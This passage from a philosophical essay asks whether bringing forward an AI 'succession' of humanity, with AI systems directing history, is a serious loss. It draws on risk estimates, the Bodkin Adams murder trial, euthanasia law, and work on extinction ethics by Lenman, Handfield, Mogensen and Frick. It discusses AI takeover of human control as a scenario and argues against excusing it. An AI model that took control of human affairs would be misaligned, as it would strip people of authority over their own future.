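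Lahav and Shah compare two futures. If dark energy is constant, the expansion rate settles at a fixed value and distant galaxies disappear from view. If it fades, as the recent measurements suggest, matter will dominate the universe again in about six billion years, and the expansion will keep slowing but never stop. The second future has no fixed minimum temperature, so Dyson's creatures could keep cooling, but their other problems would remain. Krauss and Starkman, who doubted that we live in such a universe, concluded that life there would either be stranded with a limited supply of energy or fall into an enormous black hole.

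The universe might also collapse. Luu, Qiu and Tye (2025), in *The Lifespan of our Universe*, fit the data with a model in which the cosmological constant is negative and the universe ends in a "big crunch" about 20 billion years from now. Their case relies on the 4.2 sigma figure, which has since fallen, and Lahav and Shah say the data do not favour a collapse. Even a collapse that early would come long after the Earth had lost its oceans, and none of the dark-energy results affects the next billion years.

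### What an early succession brings forward

If humans could direct their own history for a billion years but a succession ends that after 100, they lose 99.99999 per cent of the time they could have had. This figure compares the succession with the best case for humans on Earth. Handfield, in *A good exit*, points out that the alternative to early extinction is later extinction, not endless existence. Even without a succession, a war or an engineered disease could end human history long before the Sun does.

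Suppose human authorship has the same chance, h, of ending in each century. The chance that it lasts through n centuries is (1 − h)^n, and on average it lasts 1/h centuries, counting the one in which it ends. The table shows how much human authorship a succession 100 years from now would take away at different values of h.

| Chance of ending per century | Expected future | Expected loss if authorship ends in 100 years |
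|---|---|---|
| 1 in 6 | 600 years | 500 years (83%) |
| 1 in 100 | 10,000 years | 9,900 years (99%) |
| 1 in 100,000 | 10 million years | all but 100 years (99.999%) |
| None until the billion-year limit | 1 billion years | all but 100 years (99.99999%) |

The one-in-six figure is the Oxford philosopher Toby Ord's personal estimate, from his 2020 book *The Precipice*, of the risk of existential catastrophe over the next hundred years. By existential catastrophe he means human extinction or the permanent loss of most of what humanity could achieve. The figure is only an illustration here, and Ord does not expect the risk to stay so high forever.

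With a constant risk of this size, the cosmic limits hardly matter. At one per cent per century, the chance of lasting a billion years is one in a number with more than 43,000 digits. The risk would have to fall to about one in ten million per century before humanity had even a 37 per cent chance of lasting that long. So how much we lose in a succession depends much more on wars, diseases and other nearby dangers than on whether the Sun leaves the oceans one billion years or two.

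Even in the bleakest row of the table, humanity has a lot to lose from an early succession. A meaning horizon is the span of future that a project needs in order to be fully worthwhile, and the longest in the last section was 300 years. With a one-in-six risk each century, human authorship has a 58 per cent chance of lasting that long. A succession in 100 years reduces the chance to zero. Whether the years beyond anyone's horizon have value is a separate question.

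A constant risk is also a strong assumption. Suppose the risk is one in six this century and one in 100,000 in every century after it, perhaps because people learn to control the most dangerous technologies. Humanity's expected future is then about 8.3 million years. If we give this drop in risk only a 10 per cent chance, and otherwise expect one in six forever, the average is still more than 800,000 years. Almost all of that average comes from the unlikely case in which the risk falls. Anyone who argues from the 600-year figure that little is at stake therefore has to be very confident that humanity will never become much safer.

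A subtler mistake is to count the succession itself among the dangers. Ord's one-in-six estimate includes a one-in-ten chance of catastrophe from AI that does not share human aims. If we include that chance when we ask how much humanity would lose in a succession by AI, we underestimate the loss, because we have already discounted the future for the chance of a succession. The more probable a succession became, the less harm it would seem to do, even though its probability does not change what humanity would lose.

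If the AI risk is independent of the others, removing it leaves about a 7.4 per cent chance of catastrophe per century. The expected future rises from 600 years to 1,350, and the loss from a succession in 100 years rises from 500 years to 1,250. These numbers are rough, partly because Ord's category may not cover every succession. Some people might not consider it a catastrophe if humans lived on comfortably under AI direction.

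An AI company might object that a competitor would bring about a succession five years later anyway, so its own decision takes away only five years of humanity directing its own history. That can be a reasonable way to judge one company's decision, but it is a bad way to judge whether succession matters. Every company could make the same argument, and then nobody would be responsible for the loss of the other 1,245 years.

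## A doctor tried for shortening a dying patient's life

The excuse form of the objection holds that nobody does wrong by bringing forward an inevitable end. It is most tempting when the victim had very little time left. In 1957 an English court tried a doctor accused of shortening a dying patient's life.

### The trial of John Bodkin Adams

Edith Morrell, a wealthy widow, had a stroke in June 1948 that left her partly paralysed. Doctors expected her to live six months, but she lived for twenty-eight, mostly in the care of John Bodkin Adams, a general practitioner in the seaside town of Eastbourne. She had regular injections of morphine and heroin, and died in November 1950, aged 81. Rumours later spread that Adams gave these drugs freely and hoped for legacies from the rich patients who received them. Police looked into the wills of 132 former patients, and the Attorney-General, Sir Reginald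 Manningham-Buller, prosecuted him for Mrs Morrell's murder.

The prosecution said Adams had killed her with drugs she did not need before she could change her will to his disadvantage. He had prescribed 79½ grains of morphine and heroin, a little over five grams, in her last days, and Manningham-Buller argued that anyone who injected so much must have meant to kill. On the second day, the defence produced the nurses' own notebooks, which listed 26½ grains, a third of that amount, and described her as conscious until shortly before she died. The motive also looked weak. She had cut Adams out of her will two months before her death, and he received only a chest of silver worth £276 and an old Rolls-Royce, which her son chose to give him despite the change.

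By then she was dying anyway. Arthur Douthwaite, the prosecution's main medical expert, accepted that if he had seen her in October, he would have expected her to live only a few more weeks. If Adams did kill her, he probably shortened her life by a few weeks at most.

The judge, Patrick Devlin, told the jury that this would be no defence. Even though her death was inevitable, killing her a few weeks early would be murder, just as killing her years early would have been. Nobody had the right to end a life deliberately, whether the person was dying or healthy. According to a reflection on the trial on the blog RattleBag and Rhubarb, the law does not consider what a life was worth.

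Devlin then explained that when a dying patient has no hope of recovery, a doctor may still give whatever treatment is proper and necessary to relieve pain, even if it incidentally shortens life. Lawyers call this the principle of double effect. Devlin denied that it gave doctors a special privilege. He considered the untreatable disease the true cause of death. Some critics reply that a drug that hastens death is plainly a cause of it, and that the doctor is innocent only because he did not intend to kill. On both accounts the doctor needs a genuine medical purpose, and the fact that the patient will soon die anyway is not one.

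The jury had to decide whether Mrs Morrell had died naturally, whether anyone had killed her, and whether that person had meant to. It acquitted Adams after forty-six minutes. The jurors could have doubted any of these points, so the verdict does not suggest that they thought a dying woman's murder mattered less. Many years later, according to History Ireland, Devlin said that Adams was probably "a mercenary mercy killer".

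Judges continued to refer to his direction after Adams was acquitted. In *Nicklinson v MOJ* (2012), the High Court quoted Lord Mustill, an earlier judge, who said that the trial judge's directions in Adams's case were based on the assumption that active mercy killing is murder.

### How much time was left

Two later cases confirm that the length of the remaining life does not decide whether a doctor is guilty. In 1992 a jury convicted a rheumatologist, Nigel Cox, of attempted murder for injecting a dying patient with potassium chloride. He could not control her pain, and she had begged him to kill her. Potassium chloride stops the heart and does not relieve pain, so he could not defend the injection as pain relief under the principle of double effect.

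The other patient was Anthony Bland, who was seventeen when the crush at the Hillsborough football ground in 1989 cut off the oxygen to his brain. He could not see, hear or feel anything and had no prospect of recovery, but with good nursing he might have lived for many years. In *Airedale N.H.S. Trust -v- Bland* (1993), the House of Lords, then Britain's highest court, allowed his doctors to stop feeding him through a tube, because the treatment did him no good. Lord Goff insisted that a lethal injection would still have been unlawful, however much a patient was suffering. He admitted that people might call this distinction hypocritical, as many have.

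So a doctor could not lawfully kill a woman with a few weeks to live, but doctors could let a young man with years ahead of him die. Whether or not the distinction between killing and letting die is justified, it does not depend on how close the patient is to death.

Lord Goff added the example of an intruder who creeps into a hospital and switches off the machine that a doctor was about to switch off. The intruder makes the same movements the doctor would have made, but he is interfering with someone who is not his patient. This matters for anyone who describes a succession as letting an ending happen. A company that gave AI systems control over history, and said it had merely stopped resisting the inevitable, would have to explain why its position was like the doctor's rather than the intruder's.

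### What an early death takes away

Courts can treat a killing as murder without asking how much the victim lost. Philosophers have tried to explain what the victim loses, and some have said that the victim loses nothing. The Greek philosopher Epicurus argued that death is nothing to us, because it is absent while we exist and we no longer exist once it comes. If a harm needs someone present to suffer it, being dead cannot be bad for us, though dying can.

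Using this Epicurean argument to defend a succession would excuse a great deal else. It applies as much to the painless killing of a healthy child as to Mrs Morrell's death, and it does not depend on inevitability. An Epicurean can still condemn murder for the fear and grief it causes other people, but that explanation leaves out the victim, who most of us think has the strongest complaint.

Thomas Nagel's essay *Death* (1970) gives the best-known reply, now usually called the deprivation account. On this account, death is bad because of the life it takes away, even if no unpleasant experience follows. Nagel points out that we recognize such harms elsewhere. A man whose friends betray and ridicule him behind his back is unfortunate even if he never finds out.

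Nagel also considers whether death is less bad because it is inevitable. If we were all going to die after six months of physical agony, knowing that nobody could escape it would not make the agony any better, and he sees no reason why a deprivation should be different. If people normally lived for a thousand years, we would think of death at eighty as a tragedy. He suggests that it may already be a tragedy that happens to more people.

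The American philosopher Ben Bradley states the account precisely in a principle that Handfield quotes in a footnote. The value of an event for a person is the value of that person's actual life minus the value it would have had in the most similar world where the event does not happen. Suppose, with invented numbers, that Mrs Morrell's life up to 13 November was worth 1,000 and that three more weeks would have added 2. Dying that night then had a value for her of 1,000 − 1,002, or −2. If those weeks would have been miserable and subtracted 2, the same death had a value of +2 and was slightly good for her. For a ten-year-old with seventy good years ahead, the value of dying would be a very large negative number.

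Each of these sums compares dying now with dying later, not with living forever, so the deprivation account already allows for the inevitability of death. The reply that the patient would have died anyway shows only that the loss is finite.

The account gives the defender some support, because it makes the loss depend on what remains, and very little may remain for a patient in Mrs Morrell's state. But then it is hard to see why killing her would still be a serious wrong, as Devlin and most other people think. The account may be right about the loss, but the loss is only part of the wrong. Her last weeks were hers, and a killer also decides for her that she should not have them. Her complaint about that is just as strong when few weeks remain, though she could have waived it.

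### What consent changes

Traditional English law gives very little weight to a victim's consent. The judges in *Nicklinson v MOJ* quoted Lord Mustill, who pointed to old duelling cases in which a man who killed his opponent was guilty of murder even if the dead man had issued the challenge. Parliament made one small exception in 1957, a few weeks before Adams's acquittal, by reducing the crime from murder to manslaughter for the survivor of a genuine suicide pact. Tony Nicklinson, whom a stroke had left almost completely paralysed, asked the High Court to accept voluntary euthanasia as a defence to murder. The court refused and left any change to Parliament.

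The Netherlands has gone much further. Killing people at their own request is still a crime there, but since 2002 the criminal code has exempted doctors who follow certain rules. The doctor must be convinced that the request is voluntary and carefully considered, and that the patient's suffering is unbearable, with no prospect of improvement. The patient must know their condition and outlook, and must agree with the doctor that there is no other reasonable solution. At least one independent doctor must see the patient and give a written opinion. The first doctor must then use medically proper means and report the death to a review committee. *Continuous deep sedation and homicide* points out that a doctor who skips the independent consultant or uses the wrong drugs can still be punished.

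Someone with years to live can qualify under Dutch law, but a doctor who killed a patient in Mrs Morrell's condition without a request would be committing murder in Amsterdam as in London. A bill for England and Wales, which the House of Commons passed in June 2025, covers only people whom doctors expect to die within six months, and that prognosis only makes them eligible to ask. Each request goes to a panel that includes a psychiatrist, according to Westminster Brief's *Terminally Ill Adults (End of Life) Bill*.

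Consent can therefore justify what inevitability could not, which gives a handover a possible defence that being superseded lacks. The Dutch conditions suggest that this defence would be hard to establish. People who agreed to a handover without understanding it, or because rival companies had left them no alternative, would not have given the consent that Dutch doctors need before ending one life. A patient also gives up only her own life, while a handover would affect everyone. Newfoundland's vote to give up self-government is the nearest historical example of a people trying to consent together.

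### From a person to humanity

Handfield compares human extinction with individual death. On his account, a death harms someone only if a reasonably similar life that ended later would have been better for them. He applies the same test to the species, whose alternative to extinction now is extinction later. If the fact that Adams's patient would have died anyway does not clear him, the fact that humanity would have ended anyway does not by itself clear whoever ends it.

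Humanity may not resemble a dying patient. Our species is about 300,000 years old. If it could last another billion years, it has lived about 0.03 per cent of its span, equivalent to the first nine days of an eighty-year life. On the most pessimistic assumption in the last section, a one-in-six chance of ending each century, humanity can expect only 600 more years. Scaled to Mrs Morrell's age, that is about two months, so humanity would be in much the same position as her. But Devlin said in her case that the shortness of the time left was no defence.

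James Lenman would object to talk of humanity's age. In a passage that Handfield quotes, he argues that today will seem to have been our childhood if human beings go on for countless millennia, and our old age if we disappear tomorrow. A species has no proper lifespan, so it cannot die young as a person can. This seems right, so the nine days and the two months only illustrate scale. The objection does not affect the deprivation account, which compares two possible histories without assuming a natural length.

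The more damaging objection is that Bradley's principle measures value *for someone*. Mrs Morrell could enjoy another week or dread it, but humanity has no experiences of its own, and it is not obvious that anything can be good or bad for humanity itself rather than for its members. If humanity cannot be harmed, a person who ends its history early does not harm it as a murderer harms a victim.

In the Uehiro Centre blog post *Would it be bad if humanity were to become extinct?*, the philosopher Neil Levy looks for a collective loss that does not depend on individual suffering. He compares an asteroid that wipes us out in 300 years with a future in which we interbreed with visiting aliens until no humans are left. He far prefers the second, even if the asteroid kills everyone instantly and painlessly, and concludes that the survival of our projects matters more than the survival of the species.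 One commenter replies that the effects on actual people explain the difference. The asteroid cuts off people's plans, whereas those who interbreed presumably enjoy themselves, and if the aliens forced them, losing the human genome would hardly be the main concern. The commenter adds that *Homo sapiens* will probably evolve into something else within a million years anyway, and sees no reason to fight it.

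Levy answers that if unfinished individual projects make a death worse, unfinished collective projects should count too, so something would be lost even if everyone died ecstatically at a great age. That may be right, but a collective project belongs to the people who take part in it. His reply supports the idea that they lose something in common, without requiring humanity to be an extra victim. So the safest version of the analogy replaces humanity with the people alive when their history ends, because they can lose things and be wronged.

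That version also limits what double effect could excuse. A company might say that it built its AI systems to cure diseases and foresaw the end of human authorship only as a side effect. Devlin's rule applies when nobody can restore the patient's health and the treatment is proper and necessary to relieve the patient. A doctor who gave a healthy person a fatal dose of morphine for a headache could not rely on it. The company would need to show that people's need was comparably desperate and that they could not have had the cures without giving up control.

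### When everyone survives

If AI systems succeeded humanity in directing history and looked after everyone well, the law of murder would not apply, because nobody would have been killed. The deprivation account would still apply, because people can be deprived of a good without dying. In *Death*, Nagel imagines an intelligent adult whose brain injury reduces him to the condition of a contented infant. A custodian satisfies all his remaining wishes, and he does not mind his state. Nagel thinks he has still suffered a severe misfortune, because of what he was and could have gone on to be.

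People living under AI direction would keep their minds, so their loss would be smaller than this man's in one respect, but they would also be able to understand it. Epicurus's argument would not apply to them, because they would still be alive to suffer the loss of control over their history.

English law protects a person's control over their own life separately from life itself. In the Bland case, the House of Lords restated the rule that treating a conscious adult of sound mind without consent is the crime of battery. Doctors must respect a refusal even if it is unreasonable and the patient will die as a result. A surgeon who operated against a patient's wishes could not defend himself by showing that the operation had helped her.

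The doctor also could not defend himself by saying that his patient would have lost the power to refuse one day. A woman of seventy might have an illness that will eventually leave her unable to manage her own affairs. If her son takes over her money and her decisions ten years early, arguing that it was going to happen anyway, he wrongs her even if he runs things better than she did. If she had signed a power of attorney, he would have had her permission, and in England she could have cancelled it for as long as she remained capable of deciding. An irreversible handover to AI systems would lack that protection even if everyone had agreed to it.

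So the principle behind Devlin's direction does apply to humanity's control of its history, though the complaint changes. People who lose that control early can object that someone else made a decision that was theirs to make, even though human control must end some day. The principle is much weaker where nobody made the decision, because Devlin asked his jury to look for an act and an intention, and a succession that came about by drift might involve neither.

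The doctor's case is also less relevant to people born after humanity loses control. They would never have had control, so nobody would have cut it short. They could still object to being kept from governing themselves, as people born under foreign rule do, but they would be objecting to the present arrangement, whenever it began.

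## Some generation must be the last

According to the equal-loss form of the objection, being the last generation is an equally great misfortune whenever it happens. Lenman (2002) defends a careful version of this idea in *On becoming extinct*.

### Two standpoints

Lenman compares the prospect of extinction to infertility. When a couple who counted on raising children find they cannot have any, they lose one of their dearest hopes. A generation that learns it will be the last similarly loses its hopes for its long-term projects. Lenman thinks it reasonable, and often admirable, to want successors who will remember us and value our work. The wish can become excessive, as when people insist on having children no matter how badly the children will fare. It should also give way when we know that the people we bring into the world will suffer, but the usual risks of human life are not reason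 enough.

All these reasons belong to particular people. Lenman finds much less to say about impersonal reasons, which hold from no one's standpoint in particular. In a passage that Handfield quotes, Lenman writes only that the date makes "no very obvious difference", given that the end will come sometime.

Handfield reaches a similar conclusion about duration. He compares a human population the size of New York's that dies out quickly with one the size of Swindon's, a mid-sized English town, that lasts far longer. For example, 8 million people for 1,000 years and 200,000 people for 40,000 years both add up to 8 billion years of life. If every life in one history has an equally good counterpart in the other, Handfield sees no reason to prefer the longer history. This seems right, so anyone who wants a longer history has to point to something that the extra time would contain.

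Lenman's view gives little support to people who want AI to succeed humanity sooner, because the reasons he does accept apply to everyone now alive.

### What cancels and what remains

Suppose human history consists of N generations of equal size. Each has a total welfare of w, except that the last loses an amount L because nobody comes after it. The welfare of the whole history is then Nw − L. If people put off the end by one generation, the total becomes (N + 1)w − L. The difference is w, because L is subtracted once in each total.

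For example, suppose each generation's welfare, w, is 100, and being last reduces it by L, which is 50. If there are ten generations, the tenth has 50 and the total is 950. If there are eleven, the tenth has 100, the eleventh has 50, and the total is 1,050. So Lenman is right that delay only moves the loss from one generation to the next. But the longer history also contains another generation's lives, and if those lives count, that history is impersonally better.

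Anyone who concludes that the date makes no difference must therefore give w no weight and assume that L is the same at every date. That assumption is doubtful. If the last generation would lose more in an early end than in a late one, the two losses no longer cancel, and the early end is worse even if we ignore w. More than eight billion people are alive today. If the last people on an overheating Earth number one million, and each of them loses as much as each of us would, their combined loss will be about one eight-thousandth of ours.

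Warning also matters, because people who have known for centuries that the oceans will disappear can choose work that fits the time left. A succession in the 2040s would catch people halfway through careers, campaigns and raising children. The later loss could still be greater if the final population were far larger than today's. Nobody knows which loss would be greater, but it would be a coincidence if they were equal.

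Someone might also argue that preventing an end only ever gains a short delay, because whatever would have destroyed humanity this year would probably do so soon afterwards. Mogensen (2023), in *Philosophical Considerations Relevant to Valuing Continued Human Survival*, answers with an example from the philosopher Jeff McMahan. A young woman absent-mindedly steps off the kerb, and a bus kills her. If we imagine that the bus still hit her but she survived that day, we might picture her dying of her injuries a few weeks later and conclude that her death was no great tragedy. McMahan proposes that we instead imagine no collision at all, with her life up to that point unchanged. Mogensen recommends the same approach to extinction. For a succession, this means we should compare a takeover with a history in which no AI system takes over, and count all the generations between the takeover and humanity's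 later end.

### Going extinct and being extinct

Émile Torres, a philosopher who writes on the ethics of human extinction, distinguishes the process of going extinct from the condition of being extinct. In the arithmetic above, L belongs to the process because living people suffer it, while the missing w belongs to the condition because it is the welfare of people who will never exist.

Torres sorts the main positions by how they judge the condition of being extinct. On an equivalence view, extinction is as bad as the way it happens, and the absence of people afterwards doesn't make it worse. On a further-loss view, that absence is an additional loss. On a pro-extinctionist view, a world without people is better than one with them, though nearly everyone who believes this thinks it would be wrong to kill anybody to bring it about.

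These positions differ most clearly if everyone freely decides to have no children. Someone with an equivalence view would object only to whatever the last people suffer. The nineteenth-century utilitarian Henry Sidgwick, who held a further-loss view, thought a universal refusal to have children would be "the greatest of conceivable crimes". A pro-extinctionist would welcome the decision. Lenman is closest to the equivalence view, because all the reasons he finds come from people alive when the end approaches.

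The distinction also applies when humans survive a succession. Living people experience the loss of control, but the lack of human control that follows could last as long as the species. On an equivalence view, most of the harm would be over once everyone who remembered governing had died, whereas on a further-loss view, something could be missing from every century after that.

The table uses the same numbers as before to compare an end after ten generations with an end after eleven.

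| What counts | End after ten | End after eleven | Effect of delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total welfare | 950 | 1,050 | Better by 100 |
| Average welfare of a generation | 95 | 95.45 | Better by 0.45 |
| Only the loss of being last | −50 | −50 | No difference |
| Effects on particular people | Tenth generation has 50 | Tenth generation has 100 | Better for the tenth, worse for nobody |

Only the third row fits the equal-loss form. Even someone who cares about average welfare should slightly prefer the later end, because a single bad ending is averaged over more generations. This advantage shrinks quickly as history gets longer, and after millions of generations it is practically nothing.

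### Who gains from delay

Handfield, whose argument is in the last row of the table, accepts that every possible history contains the misfortune of a last generation, but he still finds a systematic reason to postpone it. The reason is person-affecting, meaning that it depends on an act being better or worse for particular people. If humanity continues for one more generation, the people who would have been last get a future for their projects. The new last generation suffers the misfortune instead, but its members would otherwise never have existed, so the delay has not left them worse off. This reason for delay applies whenever the end is due.

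Handfield uses "last generation" loosely, to mean everyone who would lose substantially from a particular ending. The longer before the ending people lived, the less they lose. He remarks that if people gave up philosophy soon after his death, this would threaten his own projects much more than Plato's similar ones.

*Offsetting the Harms of Extinction* (Da Silva, 2015) describes the reasons Lenman gives as selfish, like the joy of having children. That description is too narrow because, as Handfield points out, an impartial observer with a little benevolence would also want the last generation's projects to succeed, just as we can want a stranger's child to recover from an illness.

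The asymmetry makes the equal-loss form somewhat less attractive. That form can sound like an appeal to fairness, as if we could take the loss on ourselves and spare somebody else. If a succession this century wiped out the species, the people who would have been last in a billion years would never live, so they would be spared nothing. If the species survived under AI direction, there would be later people, but different ones. Handfield notes that any policy soon affects which children people conceive, and that after a hundred years or so probably nobody alive would have existed under a different policy. So nobody in the distant future would be better off because we had been superseded now.

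The dead may have a stake as well. In *Human Extinction and Our Obligations to the Past*, Kaczmarek and Beard argue that even a unanimous decision by living people to end humanity would wrong earlier people who gave up life, limb or livelihood for posterity, because it would make those sacrifices less worthwhile. If they are right, the loss extends beyond the last generation, and its size depends on the date. People have had eighty years to benefit from the sacrifice of a soldier who died in 1944 so that others could govern themselves, but nobody has yet benefited from that of someone who goes to prison for the same cause today. The Sun's eventual effect on the Earth would not wrong the dead in this way, because nobody would have decided on it.

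### Whether another happy generation counts

The total view ranks histories by the sum of welfare in them, so the welfare of each extra generation counts in full. If humanity ended this century instead of in a billion years, about 33 million generations would be lost, and L would be trivial by comparison.

Da Silva accepts that lost welfare is what makes extinction impersonally bad, and infers that large enough gains to living people could make up for it. An AI company might offer people alive now cures, wealth and long lives, with no human history after them. Suppose that ten more generations would otherwise follow, with the same welfare figures as before. On the total view, the bargain is worth taking only if the present generation gains more than 1,000, ten times its ordinary welfare. If future people do not count, any gain above 50 is enough, because the present generation has only its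 own loss to recover. With 33 million generations to come, the gain required on the total view rises to more than three billion, but it stays at 50 if future people do not count.

The total view also has well-known problems. It implies that an enormous population of people whose lives are barely worth living can be better than a smaller one whose members all flourish, which the philosopher Derek Parfit called the repugnant conclusion. In a paper abstract published by Queen's University, Owen Clifton raises a related problem. We think it matters terribly to postpone extinction if the future is utopian but not if it is dystopian, yet a dystopia may contain more happiness overall. For example, a hundred generations with 10 units of happiness each have a total of 1,000, while nine generations with 100 units each have 900. A supporter of the total view would therefore have to favour a succession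 if AI systems could keep a large, mildly contented human population going for much longer than humans could by themselves.

Many people avoid these results by accepting what philosophers call the intuition of neutrality, the view that we have reason to make people's lives better but no reason to create people just because their lives would be good. On this view, a couple who decide against having a child have not made the world worse, even if the child would have had a good life. Neutrality would remove w from the arithmetic and make the equal-loss form much stronger.

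The philosopher John Broome found that neutrality is hard to state consistently. Mogensen illustrates the difficulty with two imaginary people, Afryea, who has a welfare of 5, and Beom-seok, who may or may not exist. If adding Beom-seok at a welfare of 5 leaves the world exactly as good as before, and adding him at 6 also does, then the two outcomes must be equally good. But the second is better, because the same two people exist in both, Beom-seok is better off and Afryea is no worse off.

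Neutrality must therefore mean that worlds with and without the extra person cannot be ranked against each other. If Afryea is alone at 5, then by neutrality, adding Beom-seok at 1 does not make the world worse. A world where both have 4 is better than that, because it has more welfare, equally shared. So the world where both have 4 cannot be worse than the one where Afryea is alone at 5, even though she has lost something and the only other change was supposed to be neutral. Broome calls this kind of neutrality greedy because it can swallow up bad things. He thinks we should give up the intuition of neutrality, but many of his critics would rather give up the assumption that a bad change and a neutral change together make a bad change.

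Mogensen adds that greedy neutrality can also cancel out good things, which affects Handfield's case for delay. Suppose the tenth generation has a welfare of 50 if history ends with it. In a second history, the tenth has 100 and an eleventh has 50. In a third, the tenth has 50 and the eleventh has 300. If a gain of 250 for one generation can outweigh a loss of 50 for another, the third history is better than the second. But by neutrality the third is not better than the first, because the only difference is some extra happy people. The second therefore cannot be better than the first either, even though the tenth generation is twice as well off in it.

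A believer in neutrality may have to conclude that an earlier end and a later one cannot be ranked. That fits Lenman's cautious wording better than saying they are equally good. But it does not support hastening a succession, because it gives no impersonal reason to choose the earlier end, and living people still have their own reasons to choose the later one.

### When it would be better to stop

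The asymmetry does not account for how well the added people live, which is a serious limitation. A generation could escape its own loss by having children whose lives were wretched, and delay would still look harmless as long as those children would not otherwise have existed.

Handfield sets out this conflict with a simple model. The welfare of generation i is wᵢ(n) = pᵢ + sᵢ(n), where n is the number of generations there will ever be. The term pᵢ stands for private goods, which a generation produces and enjoys itself, and sᵢ(n) stands for shared goods, which depend on later generations continuing its projects. Either term can be negative. For instance, vicious injustice by our descendants might make our own lives go worse.

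Suppose that in the far future the Earth is so hot that the next generation would have a welfare of −30, or −80 if it were the last. If the present generation has children and they are the last, it gains 50 because its projects continue, but its children have −80, so total welfare falls by 30. The parents have a strong reason to continue the species, but an impartial observer would want them to stop. Handfield suggests that if creating people in such conditions harms them, ending the species might even be compulsory, since many of us think it wrong to harm the innocent for our own benefit. Cholbi similarly observes that we might regard creating people with barely livable lives, just to sustain our own values, as treating them merely as means.

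Handfield thinks this conflict is almost certain to arise if humanity lasts long enough. A dozen grim generations would not justify ending the species, because later ones might flourish and make up for them. But as stars burn out and usable energy runs down, eventually no good generations will be left to hope for, and impartial reasons will favour ending the species sooner rather than later. He expects people at that point to be reluctant to recognise this, because their own projects will be at stake.

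His argument is persuasive because it starts from the assumption that adding sufficiently good lives makes the world better and adding sufficiently bad ones makes it worse, rather than from pessimism. But the same assumption means the argument cannot be used to defend an early succession. Impartial reasons support continuing until the prospects for all later generations are bleak, and he says that even climate change and nuclear war do not yet make the future look that bleak.

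Handfield also describes the reverse conflict, in which future people live well but replace the institutions we cherish with practices we find hateful. The present generation might then prefer to have no successors, although an impartial observer would want those people to exist. He thinks this conflict is less likely, because values rarely change so sharply between generations. A succession by AI could cause such a change. People might live comfortably under AI direction while the courts, parliaments and universities that earlier generations built for them closed or became ceremonial.

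On Handfield's account, shared goods require cultural continuity, but our successors need not belong to our species. If unrelated aliens happened to produce the achievements we hope for from our descendants, that would do nothing for us. AI systems that had learned from human culture might be a harder case, but he does not consider them because he assumes that no other species will continue our culture.

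Some philosophers think it would be better for humanity to end now. Negative utilitarians count only suffering, so their view seems to imply that a painless end would be better than any continued life that contains some pain. Mogensen notes that few philosophers now take the theory seriously, and that human extinction alone would not end the suffering of animals. David Benatar argues that coming into existence is always a harm, and that it would be better if there were no more people.

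A milder argument for the same conclusion starts from the procreation asymmetry, the view that adding miserable lives makes the world worse but adding happy lives does not make it better. The philosopher Nils Holtug points out that among billions of future people, a few would surely be miserable. Under the asymmetry, their misery would be a reason not to continue, and everyone else's happiness could not offset it.

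Mogensen replies that greedy neutrality blocks this inference. If Afryea exists alone with welfare 5, then by neutrality, adding two people at 1 each does not make the world worse. Changing the two new people's welfare to −1 and 5 seems to make it better, because one gains 4 and the other loses only 2. So the resulting world, which includes a miserable person, is not worse than the one with Afryea alone. Anyone who accepts the procreation asymmetry can therefore still think that a mostly happy future is no worse than extinction. A pro-extinctionist motivated by suffering would also have little reason to welcome AI successors if they could suffer.

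### Valuing humanity for its own sake

Frick (2017), in *On the survival of humanity*, reaches a further-loss view without adding up future happiness. He argues that humanity has final value, meaning that it is valuable for its own sake and not for what it produces. In his view, great works of art, cultures and wonders of nature also have final value, and the appropriate response to such things is to try to sustain them.

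We can have good reason to preserve something for as long as we can without believing that we can preserve it forever. This is a direct reply to the equal-loss form. Conservators repair a fresco although they know the wall behind it will crumble one day. It would be strange for one of them to say that it makes no difference if the fresco perishes tonight, since it must perish eventually.

Handfield imagines that a meteorite is going to kill everyone. In one version, the paintings in the Uffizi Gallery in Florence survive for some time afterwards, but only if somebody gets a painful kick in the shins. He finds it extremely hard to believe that the paintings' survival would be worth the kick, and he is probably right about paintings that nobody will ever see again. The example need not count against Frick's view, which concerns humanity's own survival, because while humanity survives there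 are always people to value it. Frick also wants humanity to survive "in a flourishing state", and he thinks our reason to preserve it would probably lapse, or be outweighed by stronger reasons, if future lives were not worth living.

Frick accepts neutrality about adding happy lives, which exposes his view to an objection. Sustaining humanity brings a huge number of extra people into existence, and Mogensen argues that if their lives are neutral in the "greedy" sense, meaning they can cancel out good things, they might cancel out the good of preserving humanity. In later work, Frick proposed that how two outcomes compare can depend on which other options are available. Mogensen replies that the outcomes might come about naturally, without anyone choosing between options.

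*Why prevent human extinction?* (Fanciullo 2024) raises the other difficulty, which is how much humanity's value can outweigh. If every future life would be barely not worth living, and the lives were improved one at a time until all were barely worth living, survival would at some point become better than extinction. If only welfare matters, that point comes when good and bad lives balance. But if there will be 1,000 people, each with a welfare of either 1 or −1, and humanity itself is worth another 100, survival becomes better once there are 451 good lives, even though the other 549 are bad and total welfare is −98. Humanity's value would then compensate for a future with more misery than happiness. Fanciullo finds that unacceptable, and he thinks a rule to prevent it would be arbitrary.

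*Human extinction and conditional value* (2025) offers a way to avoid Fanciullo's problem by distinguishing two kinds of theory. On an outright value view, humanity has its extra value however people's lives go. On a conditional value view, it has that value only if some condition holds, for example that people's lives are good on balance. The problem affects outright views, and many conditional views avoid it, though they face a challenge of their own. Frick's remark about flourishing suggests a conditional reading. Such a condition does not seem arbitrary, since we already think this way about other things. For example, a friendship can be valuable for its own sake but lose that value if one friend starts to exploit the other.

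A conditional view also bears on a succession that leaves humans alive. A healthy population under AI direction would keep humanity's final value if humanity has that value simply as a species, but much of the value could be lost, even as the population grew, if it depends partly on people making their own history. Frick's examples of things with final value include cultures, and we do not think a culture has survived intact when a museum pays people to perform its ceremonies from a script they cannot change.

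## Science cut off before it is finished

Science is like a fresco that is still being painted, unlike the finished one a conservator tries to save. If humanity can finish what it has started, an end before that point may differ in kind from one after it, and bringing the end forward could make the loss much greater.

### Unfinished business

The philosopher Jonathan Bennett, writing in 1978, did not accept that the happiness of possible people gives us a reason to create them, so he could not object to human extinction by counting the good lives it would prevent. He still opposed it because he felt that "it would be a shame if the story stopped soon", since the story had been exciting and some of its long-term endeavours were incomplete. In the end he put this down to personal preference.

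In *Unfinished Business*, Knutzen (2023) looks for a reason for the preference that other people might share. He begins by noting that most human achievements are recent. People have farmed for only 12,000 of our species' 300,000 years. Relativity and quantum mechanics are about a century old, and scientists decoded the human genome only a couple of decades ago. Chimpanzees live much as they did millions of years ago, so it is more interesting, and more frightening, to ask what humans will be like in 200 years than to ask the same about chimpanzees. Knutzen does not think progress is guaranteed, but he sees enough of it in the past to justify cautious optimism. Someone who hears that humanity is about to end might therefore protest that we are not done yet.

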